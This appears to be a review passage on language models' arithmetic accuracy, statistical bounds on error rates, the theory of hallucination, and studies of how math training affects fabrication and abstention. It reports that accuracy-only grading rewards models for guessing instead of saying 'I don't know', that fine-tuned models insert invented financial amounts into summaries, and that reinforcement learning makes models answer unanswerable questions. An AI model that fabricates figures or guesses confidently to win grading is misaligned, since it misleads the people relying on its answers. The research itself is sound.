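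Bie and colleagues tested length generalisation in models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Most errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so that 1,234 + 5,678 becomes 12,340 + 5,678. In a close carry error, it misjudges whether to carry from a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 42 + 37, for example, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 89. These two types accounted for 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

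Close carry errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model misjudges each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is borderline, so a 75-digit sum has around 15, and a model with p at 1% would get about 86% of such sums right. A model can therefore look almost perfect on short numbers and fail often on long ones, even though it adds both the same way.

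Misalignment errors depended partly on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so a number whose length is not a multiple of three ends in a shorter group. Its accuracy was clearly higher when the length was a multiple of three. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy at the lengths in between.

By October 2026, the best models began to fail only at much longer numbers. Mohsenvand gave Sketchpad and ten other models 220 problems, 20 at each length. The other models had no tools. The table shows some of the results.

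| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60/60 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 120/120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60/60 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 120/120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60/60 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 120/120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60/60 | 18/20 | 9/20 | 120/120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59/60 | 18/20 | 2/20 | 120/120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50/60 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 99/120 |

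Each model attempted each problem once, so a gap of a few problems between two models could be chance. In many of their failures, Gemini 4 Argon and the open models ran out of tokens, which a user would notice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always finished, but their seven wrong sums looked just like their correct ones and differed from the true results in 1 to 637 digits.

Few scientists need to add 1,000-digit numbers, and on these results the leading models are reliable at the lengths that occur in ordinary work. But they were tested on a sample of problems, asked in a particular way, and scores can change with the wording of the prompt and with whether the model reasons before answering. Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did much better when the prompt included instructions than when it contained only the sum. In Mohsenvand's comparison, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems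 when it answered directly and only 3 when it reasoned first, because it kept running out of tokens.

### Testing every input, or a sample

A tester can check every input if the set is small enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, tested all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. If a deterministic model passes such a test, the result establishes, without statistics, that the model is exact on those sums with that prompt and that software.

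Testing every possible sum soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. At a billion sums per second, a full test would take around 2,600 years. Testers therefore have to use a sample, and a model that gets every sum in the sample right may still make errors on others.

We can work out how many. Suppose a model gets a fraction p of all problems wrong, and a tester draws n problems independently and at random. The chance that the model gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

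(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With zero errors in 10,000 trials, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance.

At an error rate of 0.03% per operation, the chance that 1,000 independent operations are all correct is 0.9997 to the power 1,000, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%.

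| Trials without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Chance of an error in 1,000 operations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, and the true error rate may be far lower or zero. But a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a mistake to rule out more than a 1% chance of error in such a chain. Published tests are often much smaller. OccamLLM's 9,000 error-free calculations put the limit for its mix of operations at about 0.03%, but each operation had only 1,000 problems, so the limit for multiplication alone is 0.3%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 sums of a given length right could still be wrong on about 14% of all sums of that length.

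### When real inputs differ from the sample

The bound applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 pairs at random from all whole numbers below ten billion. Only one number in a million in that range has four digits or fewer, so the sample will almost certainly contain none. Yet people mostly use short numbers. Dietz and Klakow note that 99% of the numbers in MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, have at most four digits. A perfect score on the random sample would put no limit on the error rate for numbers that short.

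The same thing can happen with rare patterns among numbers of the right length. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry runs through every column. Fewer than one in a billion random pairs of ten-digit numbers produce such a carry. A model could fail on every such sum and still pass the test, then fail in use when someone's data contained numbers just below a power of ten.

To see how much this matters, let q be the share of real inputs that belong to a type missing from the test. The model may get all of those wrong, so the upper limit on its error rate in use is

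q + (1 − q) × 3/n.

With 10,000 perfect trials and q at 1%, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. More trials of the old kind barely lower it, because q does not depend on n. To lower it further, the tester has to add problems of the missing type. The Integrated Gated Calculator's lower score on division may be a real example, since its developers attribute it to numbers drawn differently from those in training.

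Trials and errors may also not be independent. Asking a deterministic model the same question 10,000 times amounts to one trial. In use, one flaw in the model can cause errors in many steps of an analysis, for example when a table contains many numbers of a length that the model tends to misalign. The 26% figure would then be wrong, because it assumes that errors in different operations are independent.

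### When a proof can replace sampling

A finite check can show that an ordinary addition program is correct for infinitely many sums, so nobody needs to test a sample of sums. The program handles one column at a time, using two digits and a carry. If it handles every combination correctly and passes the carry on correctly, it adds numbers of any length correctly, because each column receives a correct carry from the one before.

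Mohsenvand set up a neural network to satisfy the same conditions. Software lays out the problem on a sheet and gives the model a picture of three cells at a time, along with the name of the operation. For 36 + 59, the first picture contains an empty carry cell, a 6 and a 9, and the model outputs 15. The software writes down the 5 and places the 1 in the next column. The next picture contains 1, 3 and 5, and the model outputs 9. When all three cells are empty, it outputs a stop signal. The model has no memory of earlier steps apart from what is in the picture.

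The carry cell for addition is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is either blank or one of ten digits, which makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Subtraction, multiplication, division and the other procedures bring the total to 2,446. The underlying model was right on only 12 of these before training and on all of them afterwards, in a check that took 3.5 minutes on a laptop. Mohsenvand then proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, that if a model is right on every view, it is right on inputs of every length. Without this proof, Sketchpad's 20 correct answers out of 20 on 1,000-digit sums would be weak evidence of exactness.

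The argument fails if a step can also read the steps before it, as when a language model writes out its reasoning, because the number of possible contexts is then unlimited. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, one can construct a model that passes them all and makes a mistake on a longer problem. Testing answers alone, however many, therefore can't rule out that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other actual model behaves this way. The proof doesn't show that any of them does, or that nobody could prove such a model correct by analysing its weights.

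A proof about exact numbers holds on a real computer only if rounding doesn't change the model's outputs. On the laptop, the correct token always scored at least 3.02 higher than the next-best token, so rounding would have to shift individual scores by 1.51 or more to change an output. The largest shift when the software processed several views together was 1.09, but that figure comes from random groupings of views, so the guarantee for grouped processing still depends partly on a sample. Compression can shift scores much more. In an earlier version of the model, storing each weight in only 4 bits turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9, so a compressed copy needs its own check.

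The Lean proof also assumes that the software around the model is correct, including the layout of the sheet and the order of the steps. Mohsenvand tested this software, which is a few hundred lines of ordinary code per procedure, but did not formally verify it.

Another of Mohsenvand's theorems covers problems that need several calculations. If every procedure returns what its table prescribes, a wrong final answer must come from using a table for the wrong function, choosing or copying the inputs incorrectly, or combining the results incorrectly. Suppose a user has three boxes of 12 test tubes, breaks 5 tubes and asks how many are left. If the model sends 3 × 12 + 5 to the sheet, the sheet is guaranteed to return 41, but the correct answer is 31.

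## Why do models hallucinate, and which causes can arithmetic training reach?

Arithmetic training can prevent a hallucination only if it changes the cause. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages in a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions helpfully and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the collection contained no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them all because the tests developers use reward guessing.

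### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones, so writing them is at least as hard as recognising them. Researchers have studied errors of recognition for decades, and Kalai and colleagues derived a formula that carries the results over to errors in writing. It needs a few definitions:

- V is the set of valid texts the model might plausibly write, and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
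- p gives the probability of each text in the training data. The theory assumes that all of these texts are valid.
- p̂ gives the probability that the model writes each text, and err is the total probability of the texts in E. In other words, err is the share of the model's texts that contain an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the model's error rate at recognising valid texts. A tester draws half of the test texts from p and half at random from E. The model accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it.
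- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own texts that pass this threshold and the share of training texts that do.

The bound is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Both ways of misjudging a text lead to the factor of 2. If the model accepts an erroneous text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, so it counts at least twice as much towards err. If the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training data, they make up 15% of the test, and when δ is zero, 30% of what the model writes also falls below the threshold. There are only |V| valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of what the model writes, and the rest of the 30% is errors.

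Birthdays missing from the training data are an extreme case. Each person has one true statement and 364 false ones, and the model can only spread its probability evenly over all 365. Each statement then falls just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as invalid and is wrong on the valid half of the test. With err_iiv = 1/2 and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

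Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 40% of the training data but only 30% of what the model writes. Raising the probability of all those texts together would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes the model to do this until the gap closes. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

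The proof uses only the probabilities of finished texts, so it holds for any model design. The same bound would apply to a network that computed with fractions to avoid rounding, as Ren proposes.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) first proved a bound for "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody can work out from the rest of the training data. The later theory adds user questions and the option to abstain.

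Suppose the training data contain 100 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty are about ten famous people, and the other 20 are each about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once, so here it is 20%.

If someone removed one of the 100 statements at random and looked for its subject in the other 99, they would fail to find it 20% of the time. By this estimate, which Alan Turing devised, a new statement from the same source will concern an unseen person about 20% of the time. If users ask about people in the same proportions, a calibrated base model will answer as readily as its source did, and 364 of every 365 answers about unseen people will be wrong, for an overall error rate of about 19.9%.

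The model can memorise the birthdays of the 20 people who appear once in the training data. Its errors are about people who do not appear at all, and the number of people who appear once only provides an estimate of how often users will ask about those missing people.

The exact theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). With 100 examples the third term is larger than 6, so the bound gives no information. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, a calibrated model gets at least 18.0% of questions wrong. A companion result shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the singleton rate is a good guide in both directions.

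*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2024 version. If all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is close to the probability of unseen facts. This approximation gets worse as the training data grow relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up experiments largely confirm the link between singletons and hallucination, but it also describes a case that the singleton rate does not explain. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data. Publications also tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in reference lists and in conference announcements, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural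 network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

### Rules and arbitrary facts

The singleton theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's. A paper's year, volume and page numbers can't be predicted from those of other papers either. Melting points fit less well, because a chemist can estimate one from a molecule's structure, but getting it right to the nearest degree usually takes a measurement.

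The theorem does not apply to sums, because a model that has learned column addition can add numbers it has never seen. If a developer trained a model on random pairs of 20-digit numbers, nearly every pair would appear only once, so the singleton rate would be close to 100%. The theorem would still not imply any errors, because every answer follows from the same rule.

This difference limits what arithmetic training can do. Training on another 10,000 worked sums may help a model answer a sum it has never seen, but those sums contain no information about the melting point of a new compound.

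When a model gets sums wrong, the cause is usually what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the rule or has not learned it well. They illustrate this with an old type of language model that chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it gets at least half of these sentences wrong. A network that added each column without access to the carry would likewise get about half the columns wrong. Better training or a better design can eliminate such errors.

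Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is another example. DeepSeek-V3, which receives the name in fragments, miscounted the Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the name letter by letter and reliably found one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that the error came from a poor model rather than missing data.

They list three further causes:

- **Errors in the training data.** A base model may repeat a misconception that many sources contain.
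- **Unfamiliar questions.** Some models may stumble when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because such questions differ from most of their training text.
- **Computational hardness.** If a user asks for the contents of a securely encrypted message, no practical program can find them without the key, and a calibrated model will nearly always give a wrong answer.

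### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about unseen birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages it. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability c of being right, guessing scores c points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever c is above 0.

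A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × L.

Answering and abstaining have the same expected score, zero, when L = c/(1 − c). A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t therefore sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
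|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A random guess at a birthday scores about −0.99 on average with a penalty of 1, so a model that maximises its score will abstain.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer may score lower than a fair one with factual errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that language models often do the grading, and that they tend to favour long answers and can mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

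The choice of grading can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

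In the same study, Kalai and colleagues tested how stating the penalty in the question affects Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. They then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary grading, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 with a stated penalty of 1. The other three models followed the same pattern, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has a reason to reject a method that reduces hallucination.

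All four models were still overconfident. Without the consistency check, they scored lower at stated penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by never answering.

Arithmetic training usually creates the same incentive to guess as the accuracy tests. Every ordinary sum has an answer, so a developer who rewards only correct results never rewards the model for abstaining. Only experiments can show whether such training makes a model guess more on other questions.

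### The database and the calculator

Suppose users ask Kalai and colleagues' database-and-calculator system 100 questions. The database covers 40, the calculator covers 30, and the other 30 ask for birthdays the database doesn't list. The table compares the full system with versions that lack a part, to show what each part contributes.

| System | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
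| Calculator, can abstain | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| No calculator, can abstain | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Calculator, must answer | 70 | 0 | about 30 |
| No calculator, must answer | 40 | 0 | about 60 |

The calculator halves the number of wrong answers if the system must always reply, but only abstention brings the number to zero.

The system avoids the lower bound on errors because it is badly calibrated. Suppose it learned from text in which every question receives an answer, so a calibrated model would have to guess when it didn't know. The system fails to recognise the correct answers to the 30 birthday questions, which makes err_iiv 15% and adds 30% to the bound. But it also says "I don't know" 30% of the time, and the text never does, so δ is 30% and cancels that addition.

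Abstaining is easy for this system because a program can check whether a question is in the database or is a well-formed sum. A language model has no list of the questions it can answer correctly, and adding a calculator does not create one.

Search tools can supply some of the missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

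### Is hallucination inevitable?

The same group of researchers appears to give two answers on whether hallucinations are inevitable. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 paper, calls them "inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". In OpenAI's summary of that paper, Kalai and colleagues write that they are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The two statements are compatible if Vempala is describing calibrated models, such as typical base models, and Kalai and colleagues are describing what post-training could achieve.

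In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved a more sweeping claim, that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. Suzuki and colleagues' version goes as follows.

1. Every model is a computer program, so one can arrange all possible models in a list, and all possible inputs in another.
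2. For the first input, choose a "correct" answer that differs from the first model's output.
3. For the second input, choose one that differs from the outputs of the first two models, and continue in this way.

Each model in the list is then wrong on the input that matches its position and on every later input, so model 50 is wrong from input 50 onwards.

This construction chooses the correct answers so that no program can compute them all, whereas programs can compute ordinary sums. The theorem therefore does not predict how often a model will be wrong about sums, melting points or references. The theorem also allows only one correct answer per input, and "I don't know" is usually not that answer, so the database system does not contradict it.

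The theorem does rule out a guarantee that a model will answer every input correctly, whatever the correct answers turn out to be. Exact arithmetic cannot provide that guarantee, because a model with a calculator is still one of the programs the theorem covers.

Suzuki and colleagues replied that the probability of a hallucination is what matters in practice. To prove that this probability can be made as small as one likes, they use a deliberately simple program called Rote Memorizer. It stores the answers to all short inputs in its training data and returns an empty text for everything else. If the training questions come from the same source as users' questions and all have acceptable answers, then with enough data the program will almost always have stored the answer.

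Enough training data can be an enormous amount. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of 20 characters, and the data requirement in the proof grows with the number of possible texts. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in general without making assumptions about what it is learning, though they do not suggest that real models need this much data. Addition has a simple structure that a model can exploit through such assumptions, but a list of birthdays does not.

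The reply does not show that hallucination can be eliminated either. If a model hallucinates on one question in a million and users ask ten million questions a day, it still produces about ten hallucinations a day. The probability also applies only to questions that resemble the training data, and researchers often ask about things that nobody has written down yet. But Suzuki and colleagues argue from the result that frequent hallucinations are due to a model's data or algorithm, not the limits of computation.

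Whether a model hallucinates also depends on how abstentions are counted. Suzuki and colleagues formally count Rote Memorizer's empty replies as hallucinations. If those replies counted as abstentions instead, the program would never hallucinate when trained on error-free data, however little.

A system can also sometimes avoid errors by producing a narrower range of text. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must produce more strings from that set. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can get its hallucination rate below a certain level, however little of the language it covers.

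### Which causes arithmetic training could remove

| Cause | Example | Could arithmetic training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned a reliable way to calculate | A wrong digit in a long product | Yes, within the tested range |
| The model receives text in an unsuitable form | Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK | Only if the training also covers spelling and counting letters |
| The training data lack the fact | An unlisted birthday | No |
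| The model stores the fact unreliably | A garbled reference to a real paper | No |
| The training data contain errors | A common misconception | No, except for wrong sums |
| The question is unlike the training data | A pound of feathers or a pound of lead | Only for new kinds of arithmetic question that the training covers |
| The problem is too hard to compute | Decrypting a message without the key | No |
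| Grading rewards guessing | A made-up date instead of "I don't know" | No, unless the training also rewards abstention |
| Rounding changes which token comes first | Two almost equally likely dates | No; exact number formats could, but the chosen date may still be false |
| No program can compute the correct answers | The answers constructed by diagonalisation | No, and neither could any other training |

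## Does training on arithmetic or mathematics reduce hallucination elsewhere?

Arithmetic training cannot supply a missing fact, but it might change how a model responds when it lacks one. Practising thousands of sums could make a model more careful about dates and references, or it could teach the model to always produce an answer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training on calculations or mathematics had both good and bad effects elsewhere, and much depended on whether the training ever rewarded "I don't know".

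### Invented amounts in financial summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested the common assumption that a model with better number skills will invent fewer numbers. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They compared the original, or base, model with three new versions:

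- **FT-A** learned from 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as summaries and lists of key points.
- **FT-A+B+C** learned from financial writing, 500 questions and answers about financial concepts, and 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.
- **FT-A×3.5** was a control. It learned from 3,500 examples of financial writing, to match the amount of data behind FT-A+B+C.

Each model summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from companies' annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, such as revenue in dollars, so their summaries should not have contained any either.

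Software then checked each summary against its source for three types of fabrication, which differ in how easy they are to detect. An overt fabrication is a sum of money that the source does not support, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A covert-explicit one is an unsupported quantity without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". A covert-implicit one suggests an unsupported quantity without stating it, as in "maintained stable debt levels". The table shows the share of summaries with each type.

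| Type of fabrication | Base | FT-A | FT-A+B+C | FT-A×3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 64.6% |
| Covert-explicit | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 16.2% |
| Covert-implicit | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the overt rate for FT-A+B+C as 98%, but its tables and counts support 90.8%.

The base model did even better than these figures suggest. Most of the cases counted as overt were amounts it had copied correctly from annual reports, and most of those counted as covert-implicit were faithful paraphrases. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that the software had missed only 1% of overt fabrications but nearly half of the covert ones, so the overt rates are the most reliable.

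The fine-tuned models had learned stock phrases and amounts, which they inserted regardless of the source text. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of FT-A's summaries, 80% of FT-A+B+C's and none of the base model's. Half of FT-A+B+C's summaries contained the same amount, USD 1011 million.

One source text reported 142% growth in a company's data centre revenue and gave no dollar amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. FT-A+B+C generated revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 11% and an operating cash flow of USD 1011 million. The task required no calculation, so better arithmetic could not have prevented these errors.

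### Competence and restraint

Li and Liu explain the results by distinguishing two abilities. Numerical competence is the ability to calculate correctly when a task calls for it. "Numerical discipline" is the ability to refrain from adding amounts to a text that has none, and they measure it by the share of such texts for which the model adds no amounts. They argue that fine-tuning can improve competence while destroying discipline.

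The distinction is useful, but the study gives only weak support for the further claim that training on calculations makes fabrication worse.

Restraint improved slightly with the extra data, by Li and Liu's measure. FT-A avoided inventing amounts for 3.3% of the texts that had none, and FT-A+B+C did so for 10.0%. According to their counts, the overall increase in overt fabrication came entirely from one group of texts.

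| Texts | Overt fabrications by FT-A | Overt fabrications by FT-A+B+C |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, without amounts | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Annual reports, without amounts | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 47 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Annual reports, with amounts | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

FT-A+B+C therefore became worse at keeping to the amounts in synthetic texts, which is a failure of grounding, but it did slightly better than FT-A on the annual reports.

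The study also does not show that the calculations caused the increase, because Li and Liu added questions and answers about finance at the same time. They used the control to rule out the amount of data as the cause, and they attribute the 26.2-point gap between the control and FT-A+B+C to the type of data. But in all 27 synthetic cases they describe, the control repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space. This left little room in its summaries for invented amounts, so the control's 64.6% is probably too low and the gap too large.

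It is also unclear how well FT-A+B+C could calculate, because Li and Liu tested calculation on a different version, FT-C, which they had trained only on calculations. FT-C got 3 of 50 financial calculations exactly right and 16 within 1%, while the base model got none. They report no summaries by FT-C. A model that gets only 6% of calculations exactly right cannot show how exact arithmetic would affect hallucination.

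The best-supported finding is that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of financial writing raised overt fabrication from a few per cent to more than 80%, and that adding calculations did not reverse the increase. The model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, and Li and Liu acknowledge that larger models may be less affected. They also suggest that models fine-tuned on scientific reports might insert stock statistics or p-values in the same way, but they tested only finance.

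### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the final answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how such training affects abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They then tested the models on three sets of questions that have no answer:

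- 246 competition problems from which OpenAI's o3-mini model had removed or blurred something essential;
- 600 simpler word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable;
- 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

An instruction with each question told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

All four models refused less often after the training. On the word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and test, the final refusal rate was 1% or less. Most of the models had rarely refused even before the training.

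In one of their examples, correct arithmetic did not prevent a hallucination. Someone writes a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The original problem said that the set started with 1, but the altered version left this out. A model with the ordinary training made up a count of 18 numbers and worked out that 37 was missing from the set 27 to 44. Its arithmetic was right, because the other 17 numbers have that average. But the numbers from 1 to 69 without the 7 have the same average, so the altered question has no single answer.

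The result fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. *KARL* (2026), drawing on other studies, similarly states that standard reinforcement learning with checkable answers tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after the mixed training. The last column gives accuracy on the GSM8K word problems.

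| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

All the training problems were mathematical, so the change on factual questions is a clear case of transfer. The smallest model learned little from this mixture, but its refusal rate rose to about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

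These results do not show that the models learned to recognise gaps in their own knowledge. Shi and colleagues did not test factual questions that have answers, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything outside mathematics would score 100% on the factual test despite being useless as a source of facts. A model can also tell from the wording of a question about aliens that nobody knows the answer. But a question about an obscure author's birthday is worded just like one about a famous author's, and the model has to work out which of them it can answer.

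The training data were imperfect too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered, which were meant to be unanswerable, and judged that about 87% actually were. On the rest, training may have rewarded the models for refusing problems they could have solved.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) examined how large the reward for abstaining should be. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that this balance can fail in training that penalises errors. If a model abstains on every attempt at a problem, all its attempts earn the same score, so the scores no longer indicate which attempts to encourage.

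### Effects on general ability

Mathematics training might also reduce hallucination indirectly, by making a model better at reading and reasoning in general. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for correct final answers. The table gives scores in per cent, and the supervised fine-tuning scores are for the version that imitated long reasoning.

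| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a text) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics scores, but only reinforcement learning improved all the other scores in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models.

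They summarise such results in a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

The relative gain is the change in a score divided by the score before training. On four tests that need little reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3. Almost 90% of this comes from CoQA, where the score before training was so low that an increase of 18 points is a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

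HaluEval mainly asks a model to judge, yes or no, whether a given text contains a hallucination, so it measures how well a model recognises false statements, not how often it makes them. Taken at face value, the scores show a small benefit from reinforcement learning and severe harm from supervised fine-tuning. But random guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% probably means that the model often failed to reply in the expected form.

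The changes in the models' wording support this reading. Huan and colleagues asked both trained models to write a resignation email and compared their word choices with the original model's. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens, while supervised fine-tuning had changed the ranking of 158. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suit long mathematical working but not an email.

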